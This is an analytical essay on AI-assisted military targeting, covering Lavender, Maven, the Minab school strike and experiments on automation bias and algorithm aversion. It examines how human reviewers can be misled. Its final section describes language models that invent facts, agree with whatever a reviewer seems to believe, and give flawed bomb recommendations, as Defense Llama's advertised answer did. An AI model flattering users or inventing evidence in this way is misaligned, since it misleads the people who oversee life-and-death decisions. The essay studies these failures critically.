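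*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) reports on a New York Times investigation based on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. Israeli protocols had four levels of risk, which allowed zero, up to five, up to 10 or up to 20 civilian deaths. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be hurt. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, the military leadership made 20 the standard limit, even for strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters.

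The next day, another order let strikes endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Officials called this a precaution to cap the number of strikes, but Michael Schmitt, a legal scholar at West Point, warned that officers might mistake it for a quota. The leadership removed the daily limit two days later. From 5 November, officers needed special permission to endanger more than 10 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry. These orders broadly support what Abraham's sources said about numerical limits, although some numbers and dates differ. The military acknowledged changing its rules but said that it followed the law and faced an enemy that hid among civilians.

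Whether such a limit replaces legal judgment depends on how officers use it. Its defenders can argue that it only determines who may approve a strike, and that the officer must still decide whether the expected harm is excessive. Dorsey fears that in practice people approve whatever falls below the number. One of Abraham's sources described this happening in Gaza, which the IDF denies. It would help to know how often officers rejected strikes that were within the limit.

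A limit on civilian deaths per target does not by itself limit civilian deaths per fighter killed, which also depend on the threshold for nominations. Suppose an army kills everyone on the invented lists and uses a full allowance of 20 bystanders each time. At the high threshold, it kills about 25 civilians for every fighter, because some of its targets are themselves civilians and bystanders die in those strikes too. At the low threshold, it kills about 37 with the same limit. These figures are upper bounds.

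The limit also applies to an estimate of how many people are present, which the Israeli military often based on phone activity in the wider area. According to Kingsley, officers typically assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its neighbourhood. On 16 November 2023, a strike on what the military said was a tunnel hit a house in Gaza City where 16 people had lived before the war. If the data had suggested that a quarter of the neighbourhood's residents remained, the method would have produced an estimate of four people in the house. Two survivors said that 52 were inside, because relatives had moved in, and that at least 42 died. A strict limit gives little protection when the estimate is so far off. Eleven officers said that the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, which made it almost impossible to assess the model. The military did not answer the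 newspaper's questions about it.

### Who sets the values

Israel's military leadership set the limits on civilian deaths in orders with dates and times, so reporters could later trace the changes. Much less is known about Lavender's thresholds. Neither The Guardian nor Abraham establishes who could approve a lower threshold or whether anyone recorded such a change. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024) says the organization sent the Israeli military detailed questions about its digital tools that May and had received no reply.

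An investigator who wanted to know why a particular civilian was on the list would need the person's score, the threshold that day, the definition of an operative then in use, and the name of whoever approved these settings.

Units also had their own standards for accepting a name. Some officers told The New York Times that they confirmed someone as a militant only after hearing the person talk about involvement in Hamas's military wing. Three others said a listing in Lavender was enough in some units. The military denied that this was its policy and said superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

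### Comparison with human analysts

B. told Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This argument is serious because human analysts also make mistakes, and an error rate of 10% might be lower than that of exhausted or grieving people working under pressure. To find out, researchers would need to give analysts and the program the same cases and compare both kinds of error.

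The few public comparisons of AI and human analysts concern recognizing objects such as tanks in images, which is much easier to verify than deciding whether a man belongs to an armed group. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* summarizes tests, reported by Bloomberg in 2024, in which the US military's Maven system correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and did worse outside deserts. In the same year, the head of the US agency that helps run Maven said that its models matched or exceeded human performance, according to Nadibaidze and colleagues. The two claims may refer to different models or tests.

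Records of past strikes do not provide a reliable human error rate either. The New York Times found that the Pentagon rarely acknowledged failings in public and tended to describe the ones it did as unavoidable and uncommon. A spokesman for US Central Command replied that the military investigates every credible report and tries to learn from its mistakes. A US programme formalized in 2022 could have produced better data. According to ProPublica, it called for staff to map where civilians were before an attack, investigate reports of harm afterwards and use the lessons in training.

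Detecting a vehicle does not establish who is inside it, even when the system is more sensitive than human observers. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a case from the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, when Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said that they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

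Shabibi also found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where harm increased after US forces introduced the software. This comparison cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of changes in the number of strikes or the rules for approving them. The number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that involved Maven is still classified, so outsiders cannot calculate their error rate.

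## What a human reviewer can check

A reviewer has to decide whether a target nomination is correct, often from a short summary of the evidence. In September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Even a careful reviewer with plenty of time can miss an error if they aren't shown the details that would reveal it.

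### From an intercept to a nomination

Suppose an army uses a program to search a district for people who supply rocket crews. The army intercepts a call in which someone tells a rocket commander that "Samir is bringing the pipes". Samir may be supplying rocket tubes, or he may be a plumber bringing ordinary pipes.

The army has data on only part of what Samir did. It may have this one call and none of the 50 others in which he arranged to repair a sink. The reviewer cannot tell from the file whether someone looked for evidence of innocent activity and found none, or whether nobody looked. Estimates of civilian harm can have similar gaps. Geairon points out in *Deciding under algorithms* that people in war zones improvise repairs and deliver aid by informal routes that databases often omit.

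Software then has to work out which Samir the caller meant, a task called entity matching. It links the name to a phone number, the number to a registered owner and the owner to an address, and any of these links may be wrong. There might be only an 80% chance, for example, that the phone belongs to this man. If so, proof that the phone's user supplies rockets would make it only about 80% likely that this man supplies them. Once the program stores the match as a fact, the reviewer no longer sees that it was uncertain.

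Data fusion combines the phone records with other intelligence. In a talk described in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's chief AI officer explained that the US military's Maven Smart System merges radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources into a "common operating picture". The origin of each item can be lost in the process. If two agencies received the same intercept and each wrote a report about Samir, the program may count the reports as two sources.

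A model then combines all this material into one score, such as 91 out of 100. The score does not show how old the evidence is or whether anyone considered that Samir might be a plumber. A report from three years ago may count as much as one from yesterday unless engineers designed the model to give older material less weight.

The reviewer's screen might show Samir's full name and address, the label "rocket supplier", a score of 91 and a count of two sources. It leaves out the word "pipes", which might have made the reviewer doubt the nomination.

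An army can design its software to preserve more of this. Analysts using Israel's Gospel could reportedly view the information behind a prediction, and a reviewer who opened the transcript of Samir's call might notice the ambiguity. The reviewer would still need the time and language skills to read it, and the transcript would not include anything the army had failed to record.

### When two sources are really one

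The two reports about Samir look like corroboration. To see how much they should count, suppose that 2% of the men whom the program screens supply rocket crews. Before any evidence, the odds that Samir is a supplier are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Suppose also that such a report is five times as likely to appear about a supplier as about anyone else, so each independent report multiplies the odds by five. Two of them give odds of

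(1/49) × 5 × 5 = 25/49,

which is a probability of 25 / (25 + 49), or 34%. If both reports come from one intercept, the second adds nothing. The odds are then 5/49, and the probability is 5 / (5 + 49), or 9%.

The gap grows with every copy that the program treats as new evidence.

| Reports about Samir | Probability if all are independent | Probability if all repeat one intercept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
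| 2 | 34% | 9% |
| 3 | 72% | 9% |
| 4 | 93% | 9% |

Real cases often fall between the two columns. If an agency made its own translation of the call before writing its report, that report might multiply the odds by 1.5, raising the probability from 9% to 13%. A model can also learn from past cases that two kinds of report tend to arrive together, and give the second less weight. It is less likely to detect an unusual case of copying if its data doesn't identify the shared source.

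It is harder to notice that pieces of evidence share a source when they look different. A phone's movements, contacts and call times may look like three separate signs, but if its owner has lent it to a cousin, all three come from the cousin's use of it. Unit 8200 reportedly required at least two independent sources before it put a target in its bank. Such a rule protects civilians only if someone traces each report to its origin.

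Fusion is valuable when the sources are separate. If an informant who knew nothing of the call also named Samir, the army would have good reason to raise its estimate to 34%, though Samir would still probably not be a supplier.

### Explanations and second looks

A reviewer who distrusts a score can ask for an explanation. Common methods list the inputs that raised or lowered the score most. For Samir, the list might begin with the two reports, followed by his apparent contact with the commander. Such a list can show that a score rests on weak evidence. If the most important input were a recent change of phone number, a reviewer might reject the nomination, since many civilians change phones during a war.

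An explanation of a model's recommendation describes only how the model used its data. If a caller mentions someone named Samir, the explanation will be the same whichever Samir the caller meant, because the data is the same. Some explanation methods only approximate what the model does, so the explanation may be wrong even about how the model used its data.

Asking a colleague to read the same file has a similar weakness. A check is informative only to the extent that correct nominations pass it more often than false ones. Suppose colleagues approve 95% of correct nominations and 90% of false ones. Their approval multiplies the odds that Samir is a supplier by 95/90, which raises the probability from 9% to only 10%. A colleague may catch a mistranslation but cannot discover from the file that the phone belongs to someone else.

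Now suppose the army watches Samir's workshop for a week. Suppose also that the same surveillance would find signs of rocket parts at the workshops of 80% of suppliers and 10% of other men. Finding signs would multiply the odds that Samir is a supplier by eight and raise the probability to 45%. Finding none would lower it to about 2%. This counts as independent verification because the observers collect new evidence that could clear Samir.

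The ICRC recommends designing tools so that users can cross-check an output against another source of information. This check also bears on the attacker's legal duty to verify targets. Users need to know which sources the tool has already used, or they may check the output against part of the data that produced it. Summarizing Holland Michel's analysis, the ICRC warns that users of complex tools may be "willing, yet simply unable to engage meaningfully" with the tools' output.

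### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported that 157 people died, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 deaths.

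The UN fact-finding mission on Iran attributed the attack on the school to US Tomahawk missiles and described the school as "clearly identifiable", according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, and that neither a stray missile nor an attack on the nearby Revolutionary Guard compound explained the damage. If the mission is right, the mistake lay in the choice of target. The White House and the State Department rejected its report.

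The US government had not directly accepted responsibility when the mission reported in September. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which retells reporting by Bloomberg. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that investigators began interviewing service members after an inquiry opened in March. By late October, the Pentagon had not published the findings, so much of what the public knows about the target record comes from anonymous officials and satellite images.

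Bloomberg's sources said military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Based on news reports about the preliminary US inquiry, Just Security, a law and policy journal, similarly describes the inquiry's core finding as a targeting error caused by outdated coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

The label was once accurate, because the building used to be part of an Iranian naval base, but it was about ten years out of date. Satellite images showed that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016, according to a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Post added that the school might still have had ties to the Guard's navy, but such ties would not make a building full of pupils a naval facility. Air Force Times reported Reuters' finding that the school had its own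 website and was active on social media.

An analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike, but the analyst's note was missed and the military's systems did not share information with one another, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, although the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site, and linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

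Image analysts could have compared old and new satellite pictures, but military experts told Semafor it was unclear whether anyone had asked for this (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Without such a comparison, Semafor added, reviewers who relied on old information had little reason to question the site's military label. This is hard to reconcile with CNN's account, unless the warnings never reached those reviewers or were so common that people had begun to ignore them. An alert about old data would also have given reviewers a reason to look again, but it would not have shown them that the building was now a school.

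Accounts of AI's role changed over the year. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had helped identify the school as a target. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to a common kind of human error. Semafor's sources also blamed people. Bloomberg, citing people involved in the internal review, later reported that Maven had included the school among its recommended targets for the first day of the war, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Bloomberg's account is consistent with this, as it did not describe Maven as ordering or carrying out the attack.

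The Pentagon had not confirmed that AI played a part, so the evidence that it did comes mainly from Bloomberg's anonymous sources. If they are right, Maven passed on an error that had been in military records for years. Human planners working from the same records might also have targeted the school.

Checking a label against the source it came from could mislead a reviewer. If Maven took its label for the site from the military's database, a reviewer who looked up the site there would have found that the two agreed. A recent satellite image or the school's website could have contradicted both.

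### How human-made files differ

Defenders of AI tools can reply that commanders have always relied on files they cannot fully examine. A commander who reads "Revolutionary Guard facility" in an analyst's report may know no more about the basis for that label than one who sees it in Maven. In Minab, the outdated label and the missed note could have led to the same strike without any AI.

Target recommendations were already hard to check before AI tools, but a commander can call a human analyst and ask what else a building might be. The analyst may remember a doubt that never made it into the file. With a scoring model, a reviewer can at best see how the model used the inputs it received. The advantage of having an analyst to question is smaller when the file is ten years old and its author has left.

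A model that has wrongly learned to treat changing phones as a sign of militancy can repeat that mistake across an entire population, while an analyst with the same belief would make it only in their own files. A second analyst might also disagree with the first, but running the model again on the same data will usually reproduce the error.

Older procedures also gave more people a chance to object. If one analyst identifies a building, another assesses its use and a third recommends an attack, each may notice something the others missed. The ICRC warns that when software merges these steps, an early error can carry through all the later ones.

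Software could keep better records than people do. Geairon argues that judging an attack's legality afterwards depends on tracing how people interpreted and weighed the information they had. A program can attach a source and date to every piece of information, which a busy analyst may forget to do.

After the Minab strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, which makes the software, made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World. The software can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether a building has a military or civilian use. But it cannot correct the military's authoritative databases by itself, so a person still has to act on the warning and change the record.

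## How ranking and framing change the reviewer's choice

The tool's designers choose which targets appear, in what order and with what labels, and whether reviewers see the machine's recommendation before or after forming their own view. Any of these choices can change whom a reviewer approves for attack, even if the data and the model stay the same.

A machine can influence people too much, through automation bias, or too little, through algorithm aversion, where people reject its output in favour of their own judgement despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. Researchers have found both in military experiments, and which one they find depends partly on how they test for it.

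### What is left off the list

A reviewer can question a name on the list but has little reason to think about one that is missing. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which people act on a machine's wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. Omissions can let fighters escape, but they can also endanger civilians. If a tool marks protected buildings on a map but misses a clinic, a planner may assume that someone has checked the building and found nothing to protect.

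In ordinary automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets but gives the software's choice too much weight. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this from cases where the software has already removed the other targets, so the commander cannot weigh them at all. The commentary blames institutions more than software, because military commands that reward speed and apparent certainty will narrow the choices long before a commander notices.

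The list of possible actions also affects the reviewer's choice. In the example of Samir, whose "pipes" might have been plumbing, the most useful step was to watch his workshop for a week. A busy reviewer may not think of that if the screen shows only "approve" and "reject".

The main experiments on target identification provide little evidence about what people miss when a machine gives no alert. In the West Point study by Kahn and colleagues, participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice, so the researchers could not measure such misses. To do that, they would have to leave a real target or a protected building off the machine's list and count how many people noticed the omission.

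### The order of the list

Software that ranks nominations also affects how reviewers divide their attention. Suppose a list has 100 names, and 10% of the 50 with the highest scores are false nominations, compared with 40% of the other 50. A reviewer checks the first 50 carefully and catches 60% of the false ones, then tires or runs short of time and catches only 20% of the false ones among the rest.

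| Order of the list | Caught in the first 50 | Caught in the last 50 | False nominations left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first | 3 of 5 | 4 of 20 | 18 |
| Lowest scores first | 12 of 20 | 1 of 5 | 12 |

Putting the lowest scores first instead of the highest removes a third of the remaining errors without extra work. Starting with the highest scores helps reviewers find likely targets quickly, but they then give their most careful checks to the names that need them least. An army may also rank targets by the danger they pose, and a hurried reviewer could then mistake a high rank for a sign that the identification is certain.

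Layout can also direct attention within a single screen. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) examines how people supervise several civilian search drones at once. It describes "attentional tunneling", in which a user fixates on one piece of information and misses others that are critical. In a design exercise with 26 students, 83% could not understand or validate all the simultaneous events. The revised display showed a full explanation only when a drone's confidence in its decision fell below a threshold. This reduces clutter, but users may then pay less attention to a wrong decision made with high confidence than to a correct one made with low confidence.

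### Seeing the recommendation first

Anchoring is the influence of a first suggestion on later judgement. A reviewer who sees a score of 91 before opening Samir's file may look for reasons for the high score and read "pipes" as one of them. The reviewer can reasonably learn from the score, since the model may have used data that the reviewer lacks. But the score contains the same information whether the reviewer sees it before or after reading the file, so if the timing changes the final decision, that is evidence of anchoring.

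Researchers studying flight planning raised this problem decades ago. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested software that helped 30 airline pilots plan route changes during a flight. They were concerned about "brittleness", the tendency of such software to fail in situations its designers did not anticipate. The tool's design strongly influenced how the pilots reasoned and how well they performed.

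A follow-up paper, *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, compared three designs with 30 pilots and 27 dispatchers, the airline staff who plan flights. It reports that a computer's suggestion can affect people's decisions when it comes early in their reasoning. The usual "safety valve" for brittle software is a person who makes the final decision, but that person is a weaker safeguard if the software has already shaped their view of the problem.

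Novices can also follow a computer when the evidence in front of them contradicts it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which student volunteers did cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. When the computer gave deliberately false prompts, the students made errors about 65% of the time, even though the flight instruments showed the prompts were wrong.

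People may also accept a recommendation simply because accepting is the default. Approval might take one click, while rejection requires a written reason or an argument with a superior. According to Abraham's sources, officers had to treat a Lavender nomination much like an order, so the default was to approve.

In the two main experiments on identifying targets, by Holbrook and colleagues and by Kahn and colleagues, participants gave their own answer first, then received advice and could keep or change the answer. This design measures how often people abandon a view they have already formed, rather than how much they anchor on a machine's first suggestion. It may understate a machine's influence on reviewers who start from its nomination.

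### Random advice on simulated drone strikes

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested 558 people in two studies, the first with 135 participants in a university laboratory and the second with 423 American adults online. Before starting, participants saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction caused by a drone strike. The researchers told them that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths, so never firing was not a safe choice.

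Each participant completed 12 trials. In each trial, eight aerial photographs of buildings appeared for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. The participant had to recall its symbol and rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

A robot then agreed or disagreed. It had told participants that it could process such images but could make mistakes, and that the final decision was theirs. It did not actually analyse the images, and it disagreed half the time regardless of whether the participant was right. Participants then identified the target and rated their confidence again. The robot repeated its agreement or disagreement, and participants decided whether to fire a missile.

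| | Laboratory study | Online study |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to kill when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, participants kept their answer about 98% of the time, so the fall in accuracy came from the half of the trials on which it disagreed. Averaged over all trials, the loss was about half as large, roughly 9 and 12 percentage points.

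Whether these people trusted the robot too much depends on what they could have known about it. Suppose a person is right 72% of the time, a machine is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the machine is right with probability

(0.28 × 0.9) / (0.28 × 0.9 + 0.72 × 0.1) = 78%,

so the person should usually switch. If the machine guesses at random, the same calculation gives 28%, and the person should usually stay with their first answer. Holbrook and colleagues argue that participants could have inferred from the frequent disagreement that the robot was faulty. But someone who felt they were guessing would expect even a perfect robot to disagree about half the time, and nobody learned during the task which answers were right. The experiments are strong evidence that people defer to a machine of unknown reliability when they are unsure of themselves.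 They are weaker evidence that people ignore signs that a machine is unreliable.

Self-confidence protected people to some extent. In the laboratory study, participants who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had rated their initial confidence at 66 on average, compared with 49 for those who switched. Participants were also less likely to switch if their first answer was right. But the robot's agreement, which was as random as its disagreement, raised confidence by an average of 16 points in both studies. A reviewer whose suspicion matches a machine's nomination could become more certain in the same way, without new evidence.

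The robot's appearance made little difference. The robot influenced people as much when projected on a screen as when it stood in the room. People changed 65.1% of their identifications in response to a plain machine that showed its verdicts in a text box, compared with 67.9% for the talking humanoid. A machine may therefore have a large effect without a human manner or the fluent prose of a language model.

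In both studies, participants were more reluctant to change their minds after identifying civilians than after identifying enemies. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist bad advice to harm others more than bad advice to spare them. That tendency would protect civilians if it carried over to war, but the researchers stress that their memory task does not resemble military procedures for identifying threats.

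### Confidence labels and West Point cadets

A reviewer often sees a label, such as "high confidence" or "extensively tested", alongside a recommendation. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested the effect of such wording on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at partly hidden aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as "still undergoing testing". The researchers varied at random whether the advice was correct.

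Participants changed their answer on 23% of trials with advice. The stronger label raised the switching rate by less than two percentage points, after adjustment for other factors. Experience with AI mattered more. The predicted rate of switching on an AI's advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for people with a moderate amount, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

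Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. Participants had to check the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. All three features were at least partly visible in the five easier trials, but one was completely hidden in the five harder ones.

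| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched, according to the paper's text | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Switched, according to its summary tables | 14% | 23% |
| Switched after "extensive testing" label | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched after "still undergoing testing" label | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Automation bias, easier trials with AI advice | 20 of 516 (3.9%) | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) |
| Algorithm aversion, same trials | 229 of 516 (44.4%) | 718 of 1,592 (45.1%) |

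The paper does not explain why its text and its tables give different rates of switching. The tables count only trials with advice, 2,072 for the cadets and 6,254 for the public. Including the trials without advice, on which nobody could switch, would lower the tables' rates only to about 12% for the cadets and 20% for the public, which is too small a drop to explain the gap. The comparison between the two groups is more reliable than the absolute rates, because both sets of figures show cadets switching a little over half as often as the public.

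Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser, whether AI or human, was labelled as well tested. The matched public hardly responded to the label. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' behaviour as well-calibrated trust, because a soldier should rely more on a system that has passed more tests. In this experiment, however, the advice was right or wrong at random under both labels. Responding to labels helps only if they are true, and a cadet who responds to an honest label will probably also respond to a misleading one. Whoever writes the label on a nomination therefore has some influence over the decision.

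The researchers counted a response as automation bias when someone switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice. The rates in the table understate this bias because they include trials with correct advice, where nobody could make this error. When the advice was wrong, the estimated probability of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for factors such as age, sex and practice scores.

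The gap between cadets and the public may reflect military training, but the experiment cannot establish this. The cadets were volunteers from one American institution, while the comparison group came from nine countries and answered three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools. Cadets also knew more about AI and were more likely to study science or engineering. They worried more about AI's dangers than the public did and were less convinced that it was more accurate than people, but they found it more exciting.

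### When people distrust the machine

Ignoring a machine's correct output can also kill civilians. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner carrying 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A reviewer who distrusts a targeting tool may likewise dismiss a correct warning that a building is a school.

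Kahn and colleagues' figures do not securely support their conclusion that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias among both cadets and the public. They counted aversion whenever someone failed to follow correct AI advice, and the totals seem to include people who had been right all along. For cadets, the table's total of 516 almost exactly matches the roughly 519 easier trials that should have had AI advice (236 cadets, five easier trials each, with advice on about 44% of trials). The advice was correct on about half of these, or 258. If all 229 cases counted as aversion were real, cadets would have rejected correct advice almost 90% of the time. More likely, most of them had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

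Better evidence of aversion comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports two experiments with a replica of a real targeting tool. The participants were 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the tool, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026). The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

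Shereshevsky says that the team found no evidence of automation bias, and criticizes legal scholars for often assuming it without testing. The criticism is fair, but comparing approval rates shows only whether people trust a machine less than a human officer. They could still trust the machine more than its accuracy deserves. Extra detail that makes people approve more strikes is an improvement only if it helps them distinguish good recommendations from bad ones. According to the abstract, explanations promoted "more thoughtful evaluations", which would be a more important benefit than a higher approval rate. Shereshevsky also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

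Soldiers may also ignore a tool entirely. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian trainee officers 12 short videos each. The trainees played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. A stranger appeared carrying a gun or a harmless object, such as a phone or camera. The trainees could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some videos had labels that imitated object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong.

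The labels had no detectable effect, good or bad, on the trainees' decisions. Dobos and colleagues think the trainees were confident enough in what they saw to disregard the software. An experiment with 81 people could miss a small effect, but the contrast with the simulated drone strikes is still informative. The trainees watched the stranger on video for up to 20 seconds, while participants in the drone studies had to remember a symbol they had glimpsed for less than a second. Someone reviewing a nomination built from phone records usually can't see what the nominated person is doing, and so has less evidence to check the machine's answer against.

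Research on more senior officers has mostly examined attitudes. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about what would make them trust AI in strategic decisions. Such surveys can show which features officers want in a system, but officers may behave differently when a recommendation is in front of them and time is short.

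### Individuals in experiments and teams at war

Participants in the West Point and drone-strike experiments decided alone. In an army, several people may handle a nomination. They could catch one another's errors, but each might also check less carefully because they expect someone else to do it. Neither experiment can show which effect is stronger.

These experiments also lasted only 10 or 12 trials, while a targeting officer may use the same tool for months. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A targeting tool that is usually right could therefore make its users less likely to catch its rare mistakes. Visible failures can instead make people distrust a normally reliable system. But officers may not find out which nominations were false, especially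 if nobody investigates after a strike.

Orders can matter more than any individual's bias. Participants in the Israeli experiments were reluctant to rely on a machine, while officers who used Lavender described approving its nominations in seconds. Both could be true, since a soldier who hesitated in an experiment might have approved the same nomination under the orders and pressure those officers described. Kahn and colleagues warn that standard procedures could instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory, and repeating their experiment with non-commissioned officers and officers later in their careers.

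## Language models as the interface to targeting data

The tools described so far give a reviewer a score, a label or a marker on a map. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, lets the reviewer type a question and read an answer in ordinary sentences. The model generates text by predicting which words are likely to come next, based on the question and any documents supplied with it. A reviewer who sees only a score of 91 can tell that the reasons are missing, but a model can give reasons for a mistaken recommendation that read as fluently as reasons for a correct one.

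### From a question to a recommendation

In 2023, Palantir, which makes the US military's Maven software, demonstrated how such a tool might work. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the fictional scenario, in which an analyst asked an AI assistant about battlefield conditions, received information and proposed courses of action, and then used the same screen to move parts of the plan forward. Errors can occur at each of these steps.

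The reviewer of Samir's file might ask, "What evidence links Samir to the rocket crew?" The software searches the army's databases and passes the records that best match the question to the language model. The search may return the two reports about the intercepted call but miss a record of Samir's plumbing work. Every record it returns could be genuine, yet the reviewer would see only the evidence against Samir. Asking "What does Samir do for a living?" might return different records.

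The model then summarizes what the search found. It may turn "Samir is bringing the pipes" into "Samir agreed to deliver rocket tubes", removing the ambiguity. It may also add that Samir met the commander when no record mentions a meeting. Researchers call such invented statements hallucinations. A reviewer can catch one by looking for the record behind it, but can't catch an omission this way because the summary contains no statement to check. If the search finds the evidence of plumbing work 80% of the time, and the summary then includes it 75% of the time, the reviewer sees it in only 60% of cases (0.8 × 0.75).

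Next, the model may propose courses of action. It could list three ways to attack Samir's workshop and leave out the option of watching it for a week. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) discusses another Palantir platform, MetaConstellation, which the company says can answer plain-language questions about its recommendations. The paper warns that MetaConstellation's interface could worsen automation bias and action bias, the tendency to prefer acting over waiting.

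Follow-up questions let the reviewer probe the answer, but the model may agree with whatever the reviewer seems to believe. Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of their answers, and people often like answers that agree with them. If the reviewer types "So he's definitely our supplier?", the model may confirm it. Asking the model again is no more of an independent check than having a colleague reread the file.

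### Defense Llama's advertised advice

Defense Llama is a version of Meta's Llama 3 model that the US company Scale AI adapted for national security work. Scale AI's announcement, *Defense Llama* (2024), suggested using it to plan military operations and understand adversaries' weaknesses. An advertisement on the company's website showed a user asking which JDAMs an F-35B jet could use to destroy a reinforced concrete building while minimizing collateral damage. A JDAM is a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one. The answer suggested three bombs weighing between 500 and 2,000 pounds.

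Weapons experts told The Intercept (2024) that this advice was useless. Trevor Ball, a former US Army bomb disposal technician, said that it misidentified a warhead and that the United States has no 500-pound bunker-busting bomb. He also objected to the question, because requiring a JDAM and the destruction of the building rules out the weapons that planners generally use to limit civilian harm. The answer included no objection to these requirements. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, the director of a weapons research company, considered the answer more dangerous for non-specialists, who would be less likely to question the technical errors.

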